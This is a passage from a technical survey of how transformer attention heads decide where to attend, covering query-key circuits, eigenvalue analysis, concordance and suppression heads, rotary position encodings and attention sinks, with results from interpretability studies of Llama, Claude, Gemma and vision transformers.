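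These patches replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, so they don't show what any particular query contains. Lee and colleagues examined the queries and keys of individual heads, using prompts that listed nine objects in nine boxes. They looked for two kinds of information, the object's position in the list and the word that names it. They chose nine heads of Llama 3.1-8B that often attended to the right box. They isolated position by asking about the same object every time and varying where it came in the list. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt and changed only the object they asked about, for example from the jam to a pen.

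Place usually had rank 2 or 3, and word identity usually had rank 9 or 10. The method doesn't force these ranks to be small as it does for single categories, because here the queries vary within each table. The ranks also levelled off as the number of objects increased. The exact figures are less certain, because the 99% rule depends partly on the head's arbitrary coordinates, although the true rank of ΔC does not.

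Swapping either part of the key between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. A query in one of these heads can therefore encode both the right box's place and the object that goes with it. Because place has only two or three dimensions, neighbouring places may have similar codes, which could explain why the models in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study confused places in the middle of long lists. Neither team tested this connection.

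Lee and colleagues also divided a query into a part for place, a part for the word and a remainder, and calculated how much each contributed to the attention scores. In one example, the word contributed more than the place. The two parts also each favoured a different wrong box, errors that someone looking only at the final attention pattern could easily have missed. Some of the score came from the remainder, but the method can't identify what the remainder contains, because researchers have to decide in advance which properties to look for.

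### Choosing among A, B, C and D

Multiple-choice questions combine marking and place in the list. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, turns a correct answer into the right letter. They needed a much larger model than earlier circuit studies had used, because the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%.

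Lieberum and colleagues studied multiple-choice prompts that give the question, then the options, then "Answer: (". From the final token, a few heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without making the model worse at choosing the letter. Part of the query distinguishes option letters from other tokens. The rest seems to encode which item in the list to attend to, such as the second, and the keys encode each letter's place in the list.

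Finding three dimensions is not very surprising, since the averages for four options can differ along at most three directions. In ordinary questions, the second option is also always labelled B, so these questions can't show whether the heads respond to the position or the letter. When the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, position in the list explained only part of what the heads did. They describe their results as mixed.

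Even so, the query in these heads encodes only the chosen answer's place in the list, not the question or a description of the right answer. The model has already chosen an answer by the time these heads act. An earlier head, in layer 24, attends to the text of the correct option and brings information about it to the final token, where the later heads use it in their queries.

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to examine the preceding step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A feature for correct answers was active at option B and raised the attention scores of the heads that carried "B" towards the output. Because the question comes first, the model can mark the right option as it reads the list, as Llama-70B does with fruit.

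The query side was much less specific. Some of the score came from query features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due, but some came from the query-side bias, which is the same for every token. These heads therefore favour correct answers even when nothing in the text calls for one, and the tendency is stronger when something does.

When Kamath and colleagues weakened the correct-answer feature in the keys for option B and added it to those for A or C, the model's choice changed accordingly. They could not fully explain how the feature became active at 1945. It seemed to depend on features for the end of the war in the question and at the date, but the autoencoders' errors hid the connection between them.

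## Does a head attend to keys that resemble its query?

Researchers have found heads in trained models that give a token a high score because it resembles the current token, because it differs from it, or because the two are related in some other way. Lee and colleagues attribute high scores to query and key features aligning in a small shared space, but the projections into that space can align two states that have little in common and map two similar states to opposite directions.

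The angle between a query and a key depends partly on the head's arbitrary coordinates, so the useful comparison is between the two tokens' states before projection.

### Likeness, difference and other relations

The QK circuit B = W_Qᵀ W_K gives a query state x and a key state y the score xᵀBy before scaling. If states have two entries, with (1, 0) for a first name and (0, 1) for a title such as "Aunt", the four entries of B are the four possible scores. The rows of B correspond to the query token's type and the columns to the key token's type.

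| Relation | Rows of B | Effect on scores | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Each type raises the score of its own type | 1, 1 |
| Difference | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | Each type lowers the score of its own type | −1, −1 |
| Mutual relation | (0, 1), (1, 0) | Names raise the score of titles, and titles of names | 1, −1 |
| One-way relation | (0, 1), (0, 0) | Names raise the score of titles only | 0, 0 |
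| Opposed relation | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | Names raise the score of titles, but titles lower that of names | i, −i |

The hand-worked head uses the mutual matrix, so (2, 0) attends to (0, 2) and not to itself. The one-way matrix acts like the heads in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which attended from first names to titles.

A head with more than one dimension can also give higher scores to keys that match the query in one property and differ from it in another. Suppose the first entry of each token's vector is 1 for colours and −1 for animals, and the second separates the members of each group, so that "red" is (1, 1), "blue" is (1, −1) and "cat" is (−1, 1). If B has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), "red" gives "blue" a score of 3, another "red" a score of 1 and "cat" a score of −3, so the highest score goes to a token that is similar to the query token but not the same.

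### What the eigenvalues show

An eigenvector of B is a direction v that B only stretches or flips, so that Bv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. It follows that

vᵀBv = λ|v|²

Two states that both point along v get a higher score if λ is positive and a lower one if λ is negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of matching in induction heads.

However, a matrix can encode a relation that its eigenvalues don't reflect. The one-way matrix has only zero eigenvalues, even though the score from a first name to a title is 1. Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that every state has a positive score with itself. The matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but the state (1, −1) has a score of −2 with itself.

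Splitting B into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A gives a fuller picture:

S = (B + Bᵀ)/2,  A = (B − Bᵀ)/2

For any two states, S gives the average of the scores in the two directions, and A gives half the difference between them. In the one-way matrix, S adds ½ in both directions, while A adds ½ from name to title and subtracts ½ from title to name. Because xᵀAx is always zero, A adds nothing to a state's score with itself. If a model used one matrix for both queries and keys, each head's combined query-key matrix would have no antisymmetric part and no negative eigenvalues, so the head could favor only similar states.

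A forum post, *The self hating attention head*, uses this split to explain head 1.5 of GPT-2 small, which behaves much like the colour example. From "red" it attends to "green" and "blue", and from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", but it does not attend from a token to itself or to other copies of the same token. When the text contains nothing else from the category, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. Ablating the position embeddings or the preceding attention layer had almost no effect, so the head seems to work from the identity of each token alone. Its average score peaks when two tokens' states have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

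The symmetric part alone reproduced this behaviour. The post attributes the lack of self-attention to negative eigenvalues of S, and counts 33 of them among the 64 it examined. That count is unremarkable. A state's score with itself is the dot product of its own query and key, which can be rewritten as

q · k = ¼|q + k|² − ¼|q − k|²

The first term can only raise the score, the second can only lower it, and each has as many dimensions as the query. So if a head has the maximum number of nonzero eigenvalues, exactly half of those eigenvalues must be negative. All 9,512 heads that O'Desky examined have this maximum number.

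Head 1.5 must differ from other heads in how large its negative eigenvalues are, or in how strongly the states of ordinary tokens point along the corresponding directions. The post's other test supports this explanation. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero raised tokens' scores with themselves, and reversing the eigenvalues' sign raised those scores further. The categories stayed intact. The test changed a table of scores calculated from the weights, so it does not show how the running model would respond.

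### Heads that check for a match or a mismatch

Kamath and colleagues found some heads that attend when two things agree and others that attend when two things conflict. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". It answered "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red". They found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of a banana and then compared it with the stated colour, as they had expected.

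Two sets of heads compared the colour word directly with "banana". In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, "yellow" raised the attention score with "banana" and "red" lowered it. In discordance heads, "red" raised the score and "yellow" lowered it. When they attended to "banana", concordance heads wrote features for a plausible property, and discordance heads wrote features for a discordant statement. Later layers turned these features into "Yes" or "No".

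To test this, the researchers changed only the input to these heads' queries. In the prompt about a yellow banana, they strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear conflict is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without doing the multiplication.

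The same heads helped check arithmetic. The model answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 became a 6. At "23", the query contained features for numbers separated by intervals of five. These raised the concordance heads' scores for "5" and the discordance heads' scores for "6". Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum and then compared it with 23.

The eigenvalues of the QK circuit tended to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This suggests that both kinds compare the same properties on the query and key sides, with opposite signs. For example, the state at "banana" may contain information about its colour, which a head could compare with "yellow" even though the two words are very different. Kamath and colleagues did not identify the shared properties, and they say they don't yet know what range of statements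 these heads can check.

Other heads pair features that don't seem to share any property. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). Weakening features for "opposite" in the queries of the relevant heads made the model predict synonyms of "petit" instead. Weakening features for adjectives in the same heads' keys had a similar but smaller effect. An instruction to find an opposite does not resemble an adjective, so the heads seem to have learned a relation between the two.

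### The city that does not belong

Luger and colleagues studied a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between places, along with some people and sports teams. Their examples suggest that it doesn't link teams with their own players. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

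Luger and colleagues tested the pattern with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said that all of them were in a certain country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They call this same-set suppression. It acts on the attention scores, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which attend to a name and then lower its logit.

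To find the cause, they took each country's query from the phrase "The country" followed by its name, and each city's key from a short sentence saying the city is well known. They then subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key. Subtracting the average key doesn't change the attention weights, because it cancels in the softmax, as a key bias does. Subtracting the average query removes what the countries have in common and leaves what is specific to each one.

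| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities therefore start out somewhat similar, and the query and key projections reverse the relation. The reversal does not depend on the head's coordinates, because a cosine has the same sign as the dot product, and changing the coordinates does not change the dot product. The exact size of −0.47 may depend on the coordinates, so we cannot conclude that the projections made the relation nearly three times as strong.

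The head can attend most to the foreign city without giving it a high score, as long as it gives the local cities lower ones. If each of the four local cities has a score of −2 and the foreign one has a score of 0, the foreign city gets a weight of 0.65 and each local city gets 0.09, ignoring the other tokens.

This is strong evidence about countries and cities in sentences written for the test, but the pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the examples that activated the head did not involve places, and in others it attended between places that were all in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

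### Ivory Coast and Zambia

This head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in the text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a", so the key there did not describe its own token. The pair of features that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key.

The researchers checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places and measuring the attention to "a".

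| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Attention collapsed when the place matched the Zambia feature, as same-set suppression predicts. But the median for the other countries was less than a third of the figure for Ivory Coast, so a mismatch with Zambia cannot fully explain the result. The roles also differ from those in the test sentences, where the head attended from a country to the city that did not fit. Here it attended from the country that did not fit to a word associated with the rest of the text. Luger and colleagues interpret both as cases of a broader behaviour.

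### Surveys of whole models

These cases show what individual heads can do, but researchers chose them because they were unusual or easy to interpret. Surveys of trained weights cover far more heads in less detail. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) measured how symmetric the query–key product is in dozens of models. Its score compares the sizes of S and A, and is 1 for a fully symmetric product, −1 for a fully antisymmetric one and about 0 for a random one.

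They expected the result to depend on what a model is trained to predict. Each time the token at position j helps to predict the one at position i, training changes B by a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ. A model like BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, can also use the token at i to predict the one at j, which adds a multiple of x_j x_iᵀ. If the two multiples are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts only the next token uses each pair in one direction, so training adds only one of the two terms.

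| Model | Predicts | Median symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Hidden tokens | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | Hidden tokens | 0.47 |
| ModernBERT-base | Hidden tokens | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | Next token | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 70B | Next token | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | Next token | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Next token | 0.00 |

The older hidden-token models fit the prediction well, but ModernBERT's score is close to GPT-2's. Shared keys may also help explain the scores nearest zero. In Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, several query heads share each set of keys, while in Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 each query head has its own.

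Saponati and colleagues also trained models from scratch in both ways, and again found more symmetry when the model predicted hidden tokens. Starting such a model with W_K equal to W_Q usually helped. A four-layer model trained on Wikipedia reached the ordinary model's final loss in about a quarter of the usual time, and a 12-layer one in about four-fifths. Both matrices could still change during training, and their product became less symmetric as training went on.

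A second score compared unusually large columns of B with unusually large rows, where −1 means that only columns stand out. A large column means that one entry of the attended token's state strongly affects attention scores. Large columns were much more dominant in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B (both −0.58) than in BERT-base (−0.08), though the smallest BERT was an exception at −0.79.

Neither score measures likeness. The difference matrix in the first table is as symmetric as the likeness matrix, and the one-way matrix has a symmetry score of 0, the same as a random one. Each score is also computed for a whole layer, with its heads' products added together, so heads with opposite patterns could cancel out. The survey does support the claim that models that read text in both directions tend to learn more mutual relations than models that predict the next token.

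In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) examined whether image patches attend to similar patches. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The team studied 16 models from six families, using 2,001 images that each showed a group of similar objects and one different object. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object. In deeper layers, more of the attention went to the background and to other objects.

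The weights showed a similar trend. Pan and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split B into pairs of directions, one for the query side (u_r) and one for the key side (v_r), each pair with a strength σ_r. They then averaged the cosine similarity within the pairs, weighted by strength. This average has a simple connection to the eigenvalues, because

Σ_r σ_r (u_r · v_r) = the sum of the eigenvalues of B

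The average would be 1 for the likeness matrix, −1 for the difference matrix and 0 for the other three. In the vision models, it was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. An average of 0 could come from learned relations or from equal amounts of likeness and difference.

The individual pairs suggest that learned relations account for at least some of the fall. In the deeper layers of the model DINO, patches showing an animal's face attended to its eyes, nose and mouth, and patches showing a fish attended to the person holding it. In another pair, the background attended to food. Pan and colleagues identified these relations from the images that produced the highest scores and did not test them by intervening in the model.

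The trend reversed in the last few layers of DINO and several other models, where likeness rose again. One of these models, SimMIM, had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and the rise disappeared after further training to classify images. Pan and colleagues suspect that reconstruction requires more consistency between patches. They also found that states in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the image shows. When they corrected for this, the trend remained, but the overall preference for likeness was weaker.

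Vision transformers have no causal mask, so the pattern may not hold in language models. However, the induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also matched more loosely in the middle layers than in the early ones.

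## What besides content decides where a head attends?

Besides content, the distance between tokens and the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one strongly affect where heads attend. Some heads attend to the previous token, whatever that token is. Many others give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it contains nothing useful.

### Fast and slow rotations

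RoPE turns each pair of entries in a query or key at its own speed, so the attention score is a sum with one term per pair. If the key position is Δ tokens before the query position, then

√d_k s_ij = Σ_p |q_p| |k_p| cos(φ_p − g_p Δ)

Here |q_p| and |k_p| are the lengths of pair p in the query and the key, φ_p is the angle from one to the other before rotation, and g_p is the pair's rotation speed. In the standard version, g_p is 10,000^(−2(p−1)/d_k) radians per token. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

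Suppose that in both of these pairs, the query and key have length 1 and point the same way before rotation. The pairs then add the following amounts to the score.

| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 1.00000 |
| 3 | −0.990 | 1.00000 |
| 100 | 0.862 | 0.99995 |
| 103 | −0.782 | 0.99995 |

The slow pair adds almost the same amount at every distance here, so a head can use it to compare content with little interference from position. Moving a token by two or three places can reverse the fast pair's effect, which makes that pair poor for comparing content but good for picking out an exact distance.

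The fast pair also adds more at 100 tokens than at 1, which conflicts with a common explanation of why RoPE works. RoPE's inventors argued that it makes attention fade with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that scores fade if every query and key is the same constant vector, but that with random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. It also proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key scores highest at that distance.

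### Heads that attend by position

Google's Gemma 7B has heads that use RoPE in this way. In its first layer, one head attends from each token to the token before it, and another attends from each token to itself. Barbero and colleagues found that such heads rely mostly on the fastest pairs. They describe a way to build a previous-token head that closely resembles what Gemma learned. Every position has the same key, and every query is that key turned back by one token's rotation. Each φ_p then equals g_p, and the score becomes

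√d_k s_ij = Σ_p |q_p| |k_p| cos(g_p (Δ − 1))

which is highest at a distance of 1.

A head needs more than one fast pair to single out the previous token. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token is almost exactly aligned again after 44 more tokens, so with that pair alone the head would attend nearly as strongly to the token 45 places back as to the previous one. In a head with 128 pairs, like those in Gemma 7B, the second-fastest pair turns by about 0.93 radians per token. At a distance of 45, its query and key point in almost opposite directions, which cancels the false match.

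This head does not fit the description of attention as a lookup. Its query is the same at every position, regardless of what information would help there, and its key does not describe the token.

Another first-layer head uses both position and content. When the previous token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm", the head attends to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. The fastest pairs identify the previous token, and Barbero and colleagues believe that a slow pair directs the head to the start marker.

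Across the whole model, slow pairs matter more. Barbero and colleagues measured the average lengths of queries and keys in each pair on ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to or subtract from the score. In every layer, the slowest pairs had the greatest lengths on average, although the first and last layers also made some use of the fastest pairs. The choice of coordinates can't explain this result, because under RoPE the model's behaviour fixes the product of the two lengths in each pair.

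Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs compare meaning. If so, stopping the slowest pairs from rotating should do no harm. To test this, they trained two-billion-parameter models in which only some of the pairs rotated. The table gives the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
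| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |

Stopping the slowest quarter helped slightly on Wikipedia and made no real difference on FlanV2. This only weakly supports the prediction, since stopping the fastest quarter also did little harm.

The benefit may be larger in longer texts. These models take up to about 8,000 tokens, over which the slowest pair turns by less than 1 radian. Over 128,000 tokens, it would make about two full turns, and a query and key with matching content would point in opposite directions at some distances. Llama 3 replaces 10,000 in the speed formula with 500,000, so the slowest pair turns only about 15 degrees over 128,000 tokens.

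### A few very large entries

Queries and keys also have a few exceptionally large entries in the slow pairs. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) looked for entries whose size, measured across a whole text, was more than five times the head's average. In models with RoPE, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, these entries clustered at similar places in different heads. They appeared in queries and keys but not in values, which RoPE does not rotate. GPT-2 and other models without RoPE lacked the pattern.

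Jin and colleagues attribute the large entries to RoPE. The pattern is already present in the first layer and looks much the same before and after the rotation, so training must have built it into W_Q and W_K. The comparison between models is less conclusive, since the models differ in much more than their position scheme.

To find out what the entries do, the researchers replaced them with an average value while the model read its prompt. As a control, they replaced the smallest entries instead. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in per cent.

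| Task | Unchanged | Smallest entries replaced | Largest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 76.9 | 77.4 | 4.0 |
| Judging film reviews | 95.4 | 95.4 | 11.0 |
| Finding a number hidden in a short text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about art | 93.5 | 93.0 | 64.0 |

The first three tasks depend on information in the prompt, while the last two mostly test what the model learned in training. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large entries are crucial for understanding context and much less important for recalling facts.

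Another of their tests supports this distinction. They told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Ordinary models answered questions like this correctly about half the time. Models with the large entries replaced did better, apparently because they ignored the false statement.

But the damage may be more general than a loss of context. Guessing would give about 50% on the film reviews, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its text on that task also became much more repetitive. Replacing the smallest entries is a weak control because it barely changes a dot product. The results show that attention depends heavily on the large entries, but they don't show that those entries represent the meaning of the context. Some of the large entries may direct heads to the start marker,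 as Barbero and colleagues suspect in the apostrophe head. Replacing them would then change where many heads attend by default.

### Leaving most pairs unrotated

Models seem to need only a few rotating pairs. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), models that rotated 10% of their query and key entries mostly performed about as well as models that rotated all of them, while those that rotated 4% did worse.

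Google uses partial rotation in its Gemma 4 models. Their local layers attend only to recent tokens and rotate every pair. Their global layers can attend to the whole preceding text and, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), rotate only a quarter of the pairs. The 31-billion-parameter version has 50 local layers, which look back over 1,024 tokens, and ten global ones, as Sebastian Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes. In a global layer, the score has two parts:

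√d_k s_ij = Σ_rotating |q_p| |k_p| cos(φ_p − g_p Δ) + Σ_fixed q_p · k_p

Distance affects only the first sum, so a match in the fixed pairs adds the same amount whether the tokens are ten places apart or 200,000.

The pairs that rotate are the fastest ones. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives a formula for their speeds that uses 1,000,000 instead of the usual 10,000. By that formula, even the slowest rotating pair completes a full turn in about 200 tokens. The design therefore largely separates two jobs that full RoPE combines. The rotating pairs are sensitive to small changes in position, and the rest can compare content at any distance.

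In Barbero and colleagues' experiment, models that rotated only 25% of their pairs did worse than models that rotated all of them. But that experiment changed every layer, while Gemma 4's local layers still rotate fully. The benefit of partial rotation in Gemma 4 is hard to isolate because most versions also reuse keys as values in the global layers. Raschka notes that Google's public release has no ablation that separates the effects of its changes.

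### When a head has nothing to find

Position also affects attention in a way that has little to do with distance. A softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, and the weights sum to one, so a head always attends to something. When an induction head processes a token that has not appeared before, no key matches its query. If all the scores were equal, the head would add the average of all visible values to the residual stream, and that average would be mostly noise.

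Trained heads often avoid this by attending to the first token, as Elhage and colleagues saw in their induction heads. Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. Let a be its weight, v_1 its value, and r_i′ the average of the other values that the head would have computed without it. Then

r_i = a v_1 + (1 − a) r_i′

If v_1 is close to zero, the sink only shrinks the head's output. It sets a threshold that a match's score must exceed for the head to write much. Suppose the first token always scores 4 and there are 20 others. When all of them score 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.73, and the head writes about a quarter of what it otherwise would. When one of them scores 8, that token gets 0.98 and the first token only 0.02.

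*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measures the value vectors of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B on an example sentence. The start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. When there is no apostrophe to attend to, the head attends heavily to the start marker and writes very little. The attention pattern alone would make the marker look like the most important token in the text, although almost no content comes from it.

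Barbero and colleagues trace the observation to 2019, when researchers described "null attention" in language models and a similar "no-op" in BERT. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023. They found that models that save memory by attending only to a sliding window of recent tokens maintained their performance only if they also kept the sink tokens.

### How the first token attracts queries

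The first token becomes an attention sink almost regardless of what it is. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text, 91% on random tokens, and none on a single token repeated throughout. In a model with RoPE, repeated tokens have identical states because attention averages identical values and so produces the same output at every position. Every position then has the properties that normally make the first one special, and the attention spreads out.

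Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B has a smaller norm than most others, which on its own would lower its attention scores. It still attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in the Llama and Qwen families.

1. Early in the network, usually in a feedforward layer, the model adds enormous numbers to a few entries of the first token's residual stream. In seven models, this happened with at least 98% of the vocabulary when the researchers put each token first.
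2. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every state to a standard size. The few enormous entries dominate the result, which leaves almost the same vector whatever the token was.
3. W_K turns this vector into an almost constant key.
4. In heads with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens.

The key therefore identifies the first position but says almost nothing about the token there, so it does not work like a dictionary headword.

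Models can form sinks without the enormous entries. When Sun and colleagues added a second rescaling step after each layer's output, the largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced sinks to the query bias, the way the first feedforward layer transforms the position embedding, and the structure of W_K. Models that lack any one of these three still form sinks.

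The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token, which is the only token visible from every position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found first-token sinks in two-layer attention networks with no position encoding, even though the training data favoured no position. When the mask instead treated several opening tokens as a shared prefix, sinks formed on all of them.

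### Other ways to do nothing

If heads attend to the first token mainly because this lets them write nothing, they should stop when given a better way to write nothing. Gu and colleagues tested this in small Llama-style models by giving each head one extra key with a value fixed at zero. The key was learned in training and visible from every position. Unlike the key bias discussed earlier, this key competes with the others for attention.

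The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2% to zero, and 73.3% of heads used the extra key as a sink instead. The loss was almost unchanged, at 3.72 compared with 3.73. Adding a learned value without a key had little effect on the sinks.

The researchers then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value vector. When that vector was long enough, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.9% used the first token again. A good sink therefore needs a key that attracts most queries and a value that adds little to the head's output.

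Another remedy is a gate that can shut off a head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, computed the gate from the current token's state:

r_i → r_i ⊙ σ(W_G x_i)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, W_G is a learned matrix, and σ turns each number into a fraction between 0 and 1. They trained 15-billion-parameter models with several kinds of gate and measured how much attention went to the first token.

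| Gate | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, set by the current token | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| The same, with one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On each value, set by the attended token | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, set by the current token, never below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

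The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that could close for some query positions and open for others. A gate on the values can't vary by query position, because a value is the same for every query that attends to it. A gate that never falls below one half can't shut off the output, and it left the sink almost intact.

Perplexity still improved in that last case, by nearly half as much as with the best gate, so losing the sink can't be the only reason gates help. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's position between W_V and W_O, which lets the head compute something more complex than a single matrix product.

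Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in seven-billion-parameter models. A gate that depended on the current state reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 4.5%, with perplexity almost unchanged. Gates with fixed settings left the share between 41% and 44%.

### Are sinks useful or a side effect?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer averages information from different positions, and after many layers the tokens' states can become too similar to tell apart. The researchers prove a limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final state:

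effect ≤ C^L Σ_paths ā_1 ā_2 … ā_L

L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that caps how much any layer can magnify a change. Each path is a chain of positions from the first token to the second, with one step per layer. Each ā is the attention along a step, summed over the heads, plus a term for the residual stream when the step stays at the same position. Attention to a sink leaves less attention for the other paths, which lowers the limit.

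In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further when the start marker was removed. However, removing the marker may also have disrupted the model in other ways. In a smaller model trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the attention sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. This fits the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Sun and colleagues found that doubling the training data for a model of fixed size raised its share of heads with sinks from 46% to 63%. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also argues that sinks limit mixing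 among the other tokens.

The opposing view is that sinks are a side effect of the softmax. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls this explanation widely discussed. Gu and colleagues tested it by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the weights need not sum to one. In a one-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with sinks fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought the sinks back.

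*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which a model must respond to a trigger. It proves that any softmax model that does this task well must have a strong sink at every position without the trigger. A model with ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of zero, performed about as well without a sink.

These views can be reconciled. Switching a head off seems useful, and a standard softmax model does it by attending to the first token. Models with gates still switch heads off, but they use the gates to do it. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the gates averaged 0.12, so they blocked most of the heads' output.

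The evidence conflicts more on why heads need to switch off. If the main reason is to prevent too much mixing, sinks should be most common in models trained on long texts. Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in models with about 120 million parameters. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training texts got longer.

Sun and colleagues got a different result with larger models. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens left the share of heads with sinks between 42% and 46%. When they trained models on the longer texts but counted prediction errors only from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13%. It fell to 5.8% in a model trained only on positions 2,048 to 6,144, with perplexity about the same as the original's. Limiting mixing should have mattered more in these models, because every prediction had a long context,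 but they had far fewer sinks.

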